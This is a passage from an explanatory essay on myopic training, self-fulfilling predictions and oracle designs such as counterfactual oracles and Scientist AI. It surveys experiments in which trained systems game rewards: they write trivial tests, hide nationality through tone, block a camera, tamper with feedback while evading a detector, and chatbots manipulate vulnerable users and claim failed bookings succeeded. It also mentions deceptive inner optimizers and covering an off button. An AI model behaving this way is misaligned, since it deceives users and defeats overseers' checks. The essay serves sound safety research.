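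In *IID vs Myopia*, the opening part of *Defining Myopia*, Demski says that he first accepted this account and then changed his mind. Solomonoff induction does not assume independence. Its hypotheses can describe a whole history in which each event depends on all earlier ones, and the free riders still win. Shah replied that independence was only a particularly clean example. The two therefore agree about ordinary supervised learning, where a network learns from questions paired with correct answers, but Demski's argument covers more cases.

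Demski ended the same post with a conjecture that no learning system eventually learns to take every available Pareto improvement. A commenter, Ofer, proposed a counterexample: evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of models, copy the successful ones with small changes and discard the rest. Ofer imagined a first round with random labels, so that no model could beat chance and steering later examples would not hurt a model's performance. Models with a high value of one parameter would make the second round's examples more predictable. Nothing in gradient descent would push that parameter up, but Ofer expected evolution to favour models with a high value.

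Demski asked why those models would do better than the others. If the whole population faces the same second round, every model benefits from the easier examples, so selection would not favour the models that made them easier. Ofer agreed and withdrew the claim, explaining that it came from an argument about a different, theoretical training algorithm.

Ofer's claim would hold if each model had its own users. In the keyboard example, a manipulator with private users would have a loss of 0.6 per word, compared with 1.0 for an honest model. With no free riders, selection would favour steering. Demski accepts a related exception, that engineers who can simulate an entire environment and rerun it at will can optimize it from outside, through every channel. Whether selection favours steering therefore depends mainly on which models share the altered data, and later experiments varied this.

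### Gaining by making rivals worse

A manipulator can overtake its rivals by harming them, but not by producing benefits they share. Natural selection, which Demski counts as partial agency, also rewards relative success. In the extreme case, a harmful gene spreads until the species dies out, which is called evolving to extinction.

Demski describes a Bayesian predictor with the same problem. Besides forecasts, the system produces diagnostic logs in which each hypothesis can write messages. People read these logs, especially the ones from the more probable hypotheses. A message that makes the world more predictable helps every hypothesis. But if a hypothesis writes a message that prompts people to do something only that hypothesis predicted, its weight will rise.

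Suppose that on an ordinary day, every hypothesis assigns 90% probability to what happens, for a log loss of 0.105. One hypothesis, the saboteur, then prints messages that lead people to do something odd each day. It assigns the odd event 90%, while the others assign it 10%. The saboteur's loss is still 0.105, but its odds relative to each of the others rise ninefold each day.

| Round | Saboteur's weight beforehand | Mixture's probability for the event | Mixture's loss |
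|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% | 1.71 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 3 | 90% | 82% | 0.20 |

The mixture never does as well as it did before the sabotage. Once the sabotaging hypothesis dominates, another can overtake it by causing a different surprise. A betting market on the lifespans of public figures has the same defect, because it pays well for a death that only the bettor expected.

The logs make the example clear, but Demski thinks they aren't essential. If people base decisions on the forecasts, hypotheses can affect one another through those decisions. But the saboteur does need private knowledge, because if its rivals could work out what its messages would cause, they would predict the odd event too, and its advantage would disappear.

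*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) uses relative scoring to remove the incentive to steer. Several predictors tell a decision-maker the likely outcome of each possible action, and each predictor's score is its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A predictor that steers the decision-maker towards a more predictable action makes that action easier for everyone to predict, so the gain cancels out. The main theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, which rules out a surprise that only the saboteur foresees.

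It is less clear how far sabotage could occur in a neural network, because gradient descent adjusts one set of parameters and does not weigh separate hypotheses against each other. Demski suggests a loose parallel based on the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains many small subnetworks and training mostly strengthens the ones that started out well. In that case, one subnetwork might gain by making situations harder for the others to predict.

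### Does a predictor need a model of itself?

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that the machine in Demski's story would not seek out self-fulfilling prophecies by default. Maxwell called current learning algorithms "dualist" because they treat data about themselves like any other data, with no special notion of self.

Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who believes a company is overvalued. Before publishing, the analyst realizes that the column would make investors sell, which would make its prediction false. The analyst then looks for a column that would still be true after people had read it. An ordinary predictor doesn't perform this search. It computes an answer from its input data, which can't include the answer it is still computing. If it simulated itself, the simulation would contain another simulation, and so on without end, unless it used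 a rough model of itself. Maxwell offered $100 for the first clear explanation of how a dualist predictor could go wrong.

Hubinger and Maxwell did not reach agreement on whether a trained model would stay dualist. Hubinger doubted it, arguing that if the data contain enough information about the model, it has to represent its own way of making predictions. Since training tends to favour simple models, he expected the model to keep one copy of that information, used both to make predictions and to describe the world. Maxwell answered that a model doesn't automatically understand its own code, just as people don't understand neuroscience simply because they have brains.

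Lukas Finnveden's disagreement with Maxwell turned out to be about the training set-up. With a fixed set of past questions and answers, predictions cannot change the data, so training does not favour fixed points, which are predictions that come true once made. If the machine makes live predictions and learns from what happens next, a process that tries random changes and keeps what works will tend to find such predictions. Maxwell thought this sounded more like reinforcement learning. Finnveden agreed, but noted that engineers might train a machine this way while believing they were doing supervised learning.

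Vanessa Kosoy showed that even a simple learner can drift towards a self-fulfilling prophecy. On each round, the learner predicts A or B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The learner models A as having a fixed probability, which it estimates from past outcomes, and it predicts A with that probability. If it predicts each outcome half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so its estimate moves slightly towards B. On average, A happens 1% less often than the learner predicts it, so in the long run the learner always predicts B. This happens even though it has no model of itself or of how its predictions affect outcomes.

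In a more everyday example from Demski, someone often asks the machine to predict what they will do, and tends to follow its answer. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next answers reinforce it. This process approaches a fixed point even though neither the person nor the machine is searching for one.

The commenter Bunthut won the prize by showing that a rough self-model could be enough. Suppose the machine believes that "the metal box on the desk", which is the machine itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks it how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. The records' survival depends on how carefully the person protects them, which depends on the box's answer. A low probability would make the person keep more on paper and buy more paperclips. The machine therefore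 expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability, and gives that answer. The answer is accurate, and it confirms the machine's strange belief about the box.

Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds cases in which the machine need not reason about itself. Suppose it treats another forecaster as nearly always right, and predicts by drafting many possible stories about the future and deleting the implausible ones. It will delete every story in which that forecaster is wrong, leaving only those in which the forecaster's announcement comes true after people have reacted to it. Maxwell acknowledged that deletion would not necessarily work this way in every system. Two machines that each learn the other's latest forecast could also move towards a fixed point step by step.

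A predictor can therefore influence events without a detailed model of itself. But in Kosoy's and Demski's examples it drifts to a fixed point without comparing the alternatives, and in Bunthut's it selects a fixed point because of a belief it happened to hold. The free-rider argument rules out sacrificing accuracy now to make later questions easier, and none of these predictors does that.

### Training incentives and trained models

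The free-rider argument describes which strategies grow or shrink if training continues for long enough, but Hubinger pointed out that finite training may produce a different result. An agent that optimizes through every channel might have a shorter description than one that leaves some out, and learning processes that favour simplicity would then favour the full optimizer.

Demski agreed that manipulators might be common early on for this reason, but argued that they would still lose eventually. Solomonoff induction halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each extra bit in its description, so a manipulator whose description is 100 bits shorter than its honest rival's starts about 10³⁰ times as probable. If manipulation lowers its score by 0.1 per round, the honest rival catches up in 693 rounds. If the reduction is only 0.0001, catching up takes 693,000 rounds, during which the manipulator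 may do a lot of steering.

Hubinger's other objection is harder to answer because it concerns a system that training would not select against. A far-sighted system may behave short-sightedly throughout training, either because it discounts later rewards or because it is deceptive and waiting for a better opportunity. It gives honest answers and gets the same scores as an honest predictor. Demski accepted this point. In *Partial Agency*, he also warned that free riders are less of a threat to an inner optimizer, a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. When a single coherent structure both carries out a strategy and exploits the results, few other parts of the network have the information needed to share the gains.

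Wei Dai pointed out earlier that even a myopic system might tamper with the record of the correct answer, which involves no planning across questions. Training might produce an inner optimizer whose goal is a low number in the memory cell where the computer records the loss. At first, the only way to get a low number is to answer well. A more capable version might output a string that exploits a software bug, then take over the computer and overwrite the cell.

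Hubinger thought a goal about a memory cell unlikely because it requires a detailed model of the computer. He expected trained systems to pursue simple things that are easy to read off their inputs, much as animals avoid pain and don't try to spread their DNA. Wei Dai replied that simpler goals would not fit sufficiently varied training data as well, so enough training might still produce the complicated one. Another commenter suggested that a system that aims at accurate answers might learn that they always coincide with certain contents of a memory cell, and gradually come to aim at those contents instead. If some of the recorded answers were wrong, the contents of the cell would match the training signal better than accurate answers would.

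Hudson lists four ways a predictor could come to steer outcomes without being trained with a gradient that passes through its influence on them. It might search for the prediction with the highest expected score. Some other process, such as economic competition, might select among predictors. A model trained only on historical data might carry its learned behaviour over to a setting where it can affect the result. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based updating.

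Hudson's hospital example shows how much the first of these could matter. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. As in the example of schools that gave students extra help, the actual risk changes abruptly when the forecast crosses the cutoff, so gradient descent never settles on a forecast for these patients. A model that searches for the best-scoring forecast will choose exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, and 90% of them die. The expected squared penalty is 0.13, compared with at least 0.41 for any forecast high enough to get them extra care.

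## Experiments on systems that can influence their own data or evaluators

According to the free-rider argument, a learner that sacrifices performance to steer its data loses to rivals that share the benefit without making the sacrifice, but it may win if it alone benefits. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested both cases. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by the system's own outputs.

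### A prisoner's dilemma against oneself

In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, which it can't see. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always adds ½ to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards no weight in training, so a properly myopic agent should defect. Agents trained with an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always defected.

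The researchers then added population-based training, a method for tuning learning algorithms. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, while making random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own updates were still myopic, and the rewards were unchanged. But large populations often ended up cooperating, especially when selection was frequent.

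Selection can favour cooperation because each learner has its own copy of the game and so benefits from its own past cooperation. Suppose five learners all cooperate and each gets 0, and then one switches to defecting. It gets ½ at first, so selection replaces another learner with a copy of it. Soon both defectors get −½ because of their own past defections, and selection replaces them with copies of the cooperators.

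Myopia can also fail without an outer loop of selection. Krueger and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, again giving future rewards no weight, and 10 of 30 learned to cooperate most of the time. These agents usually repeated their last move, so they mostly compared the reward for repeated defection, −½, with the reward for repeated cooperation, 0. As with the memoryless pricing programs, skewed estimates led to cooperation without foresight. The agents started in an unusual state, having just cooperated and with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this starting point, they always learned to defect.

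In a second test, a learner predicted two random numbers that both averaged zero, so its best guess for each was 0. If it guessed more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number would be exactly 0 in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 therefore added about 0.25 to the current squared error, on average, but made the first number easier to predict in the next round. Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent kept guessing 0, while population-based training often moved the second guess away from 0.

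Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours learners that cooperate. This brought behaviour close to the myopic baseline in both tests. The main exception was small populations with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

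Context swapping failed in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender. Showing an article to one of ten types of user increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender was scored on how accurately it predicted clicks. It could raise its score by making better predictions or by making its audience more predictable.

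Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed their audiences' interests more than equally accurate ones trained without selection. Swapping recommenders between audiences did not noticeably reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues suggest that swapping was unsuitable because the audiences' interests diverge, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for another. In their simulation, every recommendation shifts users' interests, so the results don't measure how much real recommenders do so.

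### Replacing later rewards with approval

A myopic agent has no reason to do work whose benefits come later, which makes it bad at many useful tasks. In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose using an overseer to restore some foresight. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and the rewards that follow, whereas MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, which the overseer must make without seeing the result.

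MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions its designers would not want. It removes the training incentive to set up later rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to make its present action look good to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the method with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks, each with two steps, using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Both training methods used the same reward at each step. The only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the first step with the second step's reward.

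In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but did not check whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting lists, it repeated one test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. This model got a lower training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

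In the second task, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the rewarded decision, while cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time. A rewarded decision scored 1 and any other scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

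The MONA model scored about 0.4, while the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher. That model's summaries hardly ever mentioned nationality, but their tone conveyed it. For example, the model described the same finances favourably when the applicant was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not.

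A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned nationality, but the penalty does not seem to be why the model concealed it. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the model still hid the information. They suspect it already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The overseer's judgement must also be independent of the result. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used the score of the copy's decision as the approval. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the copy's score brought the later result back into the first step's reward.

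In a third task, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a small grid. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects one going in. But the agent gets a point for each box, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final figures from the original researchers' released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to hacking 91.5% of the time, whereas MONA led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time and never to hacking.

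That comparison assumed an ideal overseer, because the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already behaved as intended. When they added noise to the approval, the agent had to optimize over more steps to complete the task reliably. But the more steps it optimized over, the more likely it was to block the camera.

Heath replaced the ideal overseer with simple classifiers trained to recognize intended and hacked behaviour. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most versions only once. An agent that fails at almost everything has little chance to hack, so these results do not show whether learned approval prevents hacking or just fails to teach the task.

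### What MONA costs

MONA can let an agent improve on an expert's decisions rather than only imitate them. Suppose the overseer's approval correctly reflects how good each action would be if an expert took over afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly optimizes this approval does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it can choose a better action than the expert would.

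The agent may still miss good plans that the overseer doesn't recognize. Farquhar and colleagues' example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In 2025, they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm.

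They also report an inconclusive experiment with two bidders in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it. The bidders sometimes tried exchanging information about their limits, but they settled into competitive bidding under both methods, so the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### Blocking influence on the evaluator

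A myopic agent can still benefit from an action that immediately changes its own score. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove this incentive. At each step, the agent independently draws two actions from the same policy, performs one, and receives an approval score for the other. If the performed action corrupts the feedback, it affects the other action's score rather than its own.

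Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next score the agent receives. If the agent gets feedback on the action it performs, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. Now suppose it performs each action half the time and gets feedback on a separately sampled action. Tampering then adds the same 5 points on average to both scores, so working averages 6 and tampering averages 5.

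Uesato and colleagues studied feedback tampering in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks recorded the agent's feedback, and the agent could change the recorded feedback by moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than a set amount.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
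|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Myopic approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often agents disturb them by accident. Myopic training accounted for most of the reduction in tampering. The myopic agents did not seek out the blocks, but they used any they came across while collecting apples. Wei Dai had raised this problem about myopic systems that alter the record of the present answer. Decoupling reduced this tampering too, and with policy gradients it brought the rate down to the accidental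 level.

Penalizing detected tampering did not work. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a previously unseen agent, but an agent trained against the detector learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The guarantee for decoupled approval assumes that tampering changes the score of every action equally. It doesn't cover an action that raises only its own score, such as persuading a supervisor that this action is good. The supervisor also has to judge actions that the agent never performs. In the experiment, a network trained on uncorrupted rewards made these judgments, so the approval was much more reliable than a person's might be.

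### Systems trained on users' reactions

Users who rate a system are its evaluators, and the system can influence them through its ordinary output. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies by Carroll and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh and Evans as evidence that recommender systems can have an incentive to influence people in harmful ways, and examines whether chatbots have the same problem.

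Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on this feedback, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, a booking tool failed without the user knowing, and the chatbot learned to claim it had made the booking. In another, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted approval for it.

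At first, every simulated user rewarded such encouragement. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy-like conversations so that only 2% of users did. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else appropriate advice. This selectivity made the behaviour hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot scored about the same as before training.

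The researchers added conventional safety examples to the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

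Other models with up to 27 billion parameters developed similar behaviour. No real users took part, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated reactions were unrealistic. They argue that the risk remains if even a small share of real users would reward harmful replies.

Myopic training would not have solved this problem. In the therapy-like conversations, each user rated a single reply, so there were no later rewards for myopic training to remove. When the researchers trained over as many as ten turns, learning became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much. A better long-horizon method might give a different result.

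### An untested question about forecasters

A limited search found theory and surveys, but no experiment that tests whether language models used as forecasters distort their predictions when those predictions can affect the outcome. Krueger and colleagues' number-guessing test is the closest evidence here, but its learner only adjusts two numbers and has no information about an audience.

Researchers could ask a model to forecast the same event once in secret and once in public. Even an honest model's two forecasts could differ, because the public forecast should account for how people will react to it. To detect distortion, the researchers would have to compare the public forecast with how often the event happens after publication. They would also need to repeat the experiment in cases where a dishonest forecast would score better, since otherwise even a model that optimized its influence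 would have no reason to distort its forecast.

### When cutting a channel worked

In these experiments, removing a channel from training worked best when no other part of training restored it. Selection between learners restored it in Krueger and colleagues' tests, and the frozen model's decisions restored it in the loan task. Engineers could easily introduce either by accident, because they might use population-based training to tune a system, or a trial run that seems sensible for improving an overseer's judgement.

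MONA also works only against hacks whose payoff comes in a later step than the action, so it does not stop hacks that need only one step. For instance, a model could write good tests and then write a program that contains only the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend using steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. But the chatbot experiments show that a single reply can be enough to manipulate a user, so shorter steps help only if someone can recognize a harmful one.

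Removing an incentive can also undo behaviour an agent has already learned. In the box-pushing task, Farquhar and colleagues started one agent with a policy that always blocked the camera, then used MONA to train it to push in a single box instead. This worked because the agent kept blocking the camera during training, where doing so no longer increased its reward. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might still pursue multi-step hacks for reasons unrelated to the rewards in MONA training. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether agents that avoid tampering in training would avoid it in unfamiliar situations.

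## Predictors designed to have no stake in outcomes

Some designers try to build AI systems whose training never rewards them for influencing what they predict. Most proposals for such systems concern oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions.

### Scoring only unread answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from a pessimistic assumption. Among all the answers an oracle could give, at least one would lead people to release it from their control, and the oracle would get its highest possible reward if they did. Their "counterfactual oracle" removes the reward for giving that answer. Once the oracle has answered, a random device picks one of two procedures:

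- Usually, the operators switch the oracle off without any reward, and only then read its answer.
- Occasionally, the device hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.

Let E be the event that the device hides the answer, F the quantity to be forecast, and S(F, o) a proper score for the answer o. The oracle's expected reward is

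P(E) × (average of S(F, o) given E).

Readers' reactions do not appear in this formula, because the reward is zero whenever there are readers. The best answer is therefore the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) makes the same point with a causal graph. The actual state of the world does not influence the oracle's reward, so the oracle has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

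The random choice has another advantage, according to *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An oracle that can't predict the device can't limit its honest answers to the times when it will be scored.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6, publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8, while a published forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones.

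Heitzig objects that such an answer describes the wrong world, because anyone who reads it knows it has been read. An investor deciding whether to buy shares in the company has little use for the figure 6. A warning, however, often should describe what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can prevent from coming true.

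The design also requires many questions, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, 1,000 training examples require about 100,000 questions. Operators must be able to measure the outcome without using the answer. For example, a question about whether a medical treatment will work can train the oracle only if somebody tests the treatment even when the answer is hidden.

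The operators also cannot ask a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is hidden, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. A commenter on the *Counterfactual Oracles* post noted that separate organizations could cause this problem by accident if each hid some of its own oracle's answers while the others' answers stayed public. The oracles would then learn from outcomes that other oracles had influenced.

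*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which answers are hidden only inside the oracle's planning model, so people can read every real answer. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) shows that the oracle doesn't need a reward function either. It can predict the next observation assuming that nobody will see its prediction. Comparing this prediction with one made without that assumption gives an estimate of how much publication would change the outcome.

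Armstrong also extends the method to agents that act. The designers choose a variable b that the agent should not try to influence, and a default action d. The agent then values each action a at

the sum over all values of b of P(b | d) × (expected score given b and a).

Armstrong's rule gives b the probabilities it would have under the default action, whatever the agent does. Suppose a robot gets 100 points for finishing a job and nothing if someone presses its off button, which normally happens 10% of the time. Covering the button would lower the reward for finishing to 99 points and the chance of a press to 1%. A full agent expects 0.9 × 100 = 90 points if it leaves the button uncovered and 0.99 × 99 ≈ 98 if it covers it, so it covers the button. Under Armstrong's rule, the chance of a press stays at 10% in the calculation, so covering the button is worth only 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 points and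 the robot leaves it uncovered.

### The backward-facing oracle

A backward-facing oracle fits a function to past questions and outcomes, then applies it to the next question. Past outcomes can no longer change, so the oracle gets no credit for influencing them. But people read all its answers, so the past outcomes include some that its earlier answers affected. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if the forecasts of one such oracle converge, they converge to a fixed point under mild technical conditions.

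Suppose the company above earned 6 before anyone published a forecast, and the oracle always forecasts the average of past profits. Its first forecast is 6, and the company earns 7.8. Its second is 6.9, and the company earns 8.34. The forecasts slowly approach 10.5, reaching about 10.2 after 1,000 rounds. Unlike the counterfactual oracle's forecasts, these approach what the company earns when people read them.

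However, the oracle can mistake its own influence for a pattern in the data. Suppose the self-fulfilling 90% forecasts in the earlier bank example happened to fall on Fridays. The oracle may conclude that runs are more likely on Fridays. If it keeps announcing 90% on Fridays, the results will keep confirming the mistake.

### Scientist AI

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a more elaborate design called Scientist AI. Earlier work on oracles mostly looked for ways to contain an existing superintelligence. Bengio and colleagues instead want to train a system so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

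The central component, the Predictor, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true. Training pushes Q towards the Bayesian posterior Pₙ, the probabilities that follow from a prior and a dataset of n records. The dataset stays fixed throughout a training run, so the Predictor's answers cannot change the target. Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because preferences about the effects of its answers do not influence them, though the answers can still be wrong.

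Training on ordinary text teaches a model to write what people would write, which may also lead it to imitate their aims. To prevent this, software first labels each record as either a direct observation or a report that someone said something. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as direct observations. A report might state that the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the Earth is doing so.

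When a record reports a claim, Scientist AI must consider the claim's truth as a possible explanation for the report. It is meant to estimate the probability that the claim is true separately from the probability that the claim will be reported. Suppose a new drug has a 20% chance of working, and a press release about it would be favourable with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.8 if it doesn't. If press releases are independent given whether the drug works, then after two favourable ones the next has an 82% chance of being favourable, but the drug has only a 24% chance of working.

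The separation depends on some untested assumptions. One is that facts about the world will usually explain people's statements better than other statements do. Another is that the Predictor will understand questions about facts even in subjects where its data consist almost entirely of claims. Bengio and colleagues say experiments should check these assumptions. They list what the labelling software must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

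### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, neither updates to the Predictor nor choices between its saved versions may depend on the actual, predicted, or desired effects of its published answers. The Predictor can still learn that announcing a shortage tends to cause one, but training never rewards it for causing or preventing a shortage.

One suggested way to follow this rule is to put a stop-gradient between two parts of the Predictor's loss. The first part trains its explanations of past data, and the second trains the predictions about the future that build on them. The stop-gradient keeps the second part from changing the explanations.

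Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance as a symmetry. Future events can be relabelled without changing the past or any prior probability, for instance by swapping heads and tails in all future tosses of a fair coin. Training must treat a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart the same way.

In their example, a counter moves one step left or right along a number line each turn. The probability that it moves right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in this range is accurate, so requiring accuracy would not stop a Predictor from steering the counter. To bring the counter to +5 from both sides, the Predictor would have to forecast a more than 50% chance of moving right at both 3 and −3. But a Predictor that treats left and right symmetrically must forecast 30% at −3 if it forecasts 70% at 3, so it can't steer the counter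 to +5.

It could still steer the counter to 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 where it is. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They apply the requirement to the training process rather than to every Predictor it produces, because an imperfect Predictor's errors will rarely be symmetrical. It would be hard to verify from behaviour alone that a training process meets the requirement.

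### Published forecasts as interventions

A predictor also needs to distinguish what it observes from what it does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) explains how sequence models, such as language models, can confuse the two. Suppose a model learns from medical records in which half the patients have a bacterial infection. The doctors saw test results that the records leave out, and they prescribed antibiotics to 90% of the infected patients and 10% of the others. The model then prescribes antibiotics to a new patient without seeing any test results. If it treats its own prescription as one more entry in the records, it will conclude that the patient is 90% likely to be infected.

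Ortega and colleagues call such mistakes delusions. They arise when something hidden from the model, like the test results here, affected both the actions and the outcomes in its data. The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, using the do-operator described earlier, which keeps the chance of infection at 50%.

Scientist AI treats its own published forecasts in the same way. To find out what would happen if a newspaper announced a 90% chance of a bank run, the Predictor estimates

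Q(run | do(published forecast = 90%)).

The announcement can change the Predictor's estimate of future withdrawals but not its estimate of how many bad loans the bank has already made. During training, no learning signal may pass back through the published forecast.

The design therefore keeps published answers from feeding back into the current training run, but those answers can still affect the world. In a summary of Bengio's plans, the podcast host Robert Wiblin compares the Predictor to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. The comparison fits how the Predictor learns, but unlike a forecast of rain, a forecast of a bank run can cause what it predicts.

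### Deciding what to publish

A separate program, the Scaffold, decides which answers to release by looking for a fixed point. If there are several, as with the bank, it chooses among them using explicit criteria that people can audit, such as a lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig's set-valued answers could replace that choice.

For the company that would have earned 6, the three designs give these results:

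| Design | Learns from | Published forecast | Profit that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual oracle | Outcomes of hidden forecasts | 6 | 7.8 |
| Backward-facing oracle | All past outcomes | Rises slowly from 6 towards 10.5 | Rises from 7.8 towards 10.5 |
| Scientist AI | A fixed dataset | 10.5, if it predicts the reaction correctly | 10.5 |

Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a "Guardrail" to estimate the probability, p, of a specified harm, H, both if it releases the answer and if it releases nothing. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more.

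Suppose that H is a bank run, that a run has a 30% chance if the newspaper publishes nothing, and that α is 0.5. Announcing 90% would raise the log-odds from −0.85 to 2.20, so the Scaffold withholds that forecast. Announcing 10% would lower the risk, so the Scaffold can release it. The Scaffold is steering events, which Bengio and colleagues accept because they want to keep goals in code that people can inspect instead of in a network's weights.

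People still have to decide what counts as harm. The rule also assumes that saying nothing is the cautious option, which would be false for a system that warns of gas leaks.

### The safety theorem

The Guardrail relies on the Predictor's own risk estimates, so it could let dangerous answers through if the Predictor consistently underestimated a particular harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with never publishing anything. They measure this increase with the ideal posterior Pₙ, so a hazard that the data do not reveal would not count.

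Their main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor. They group Predictors into bands with similar training loss and define two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the networks have random starting weights.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that share within a band.

At every step of training,

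P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

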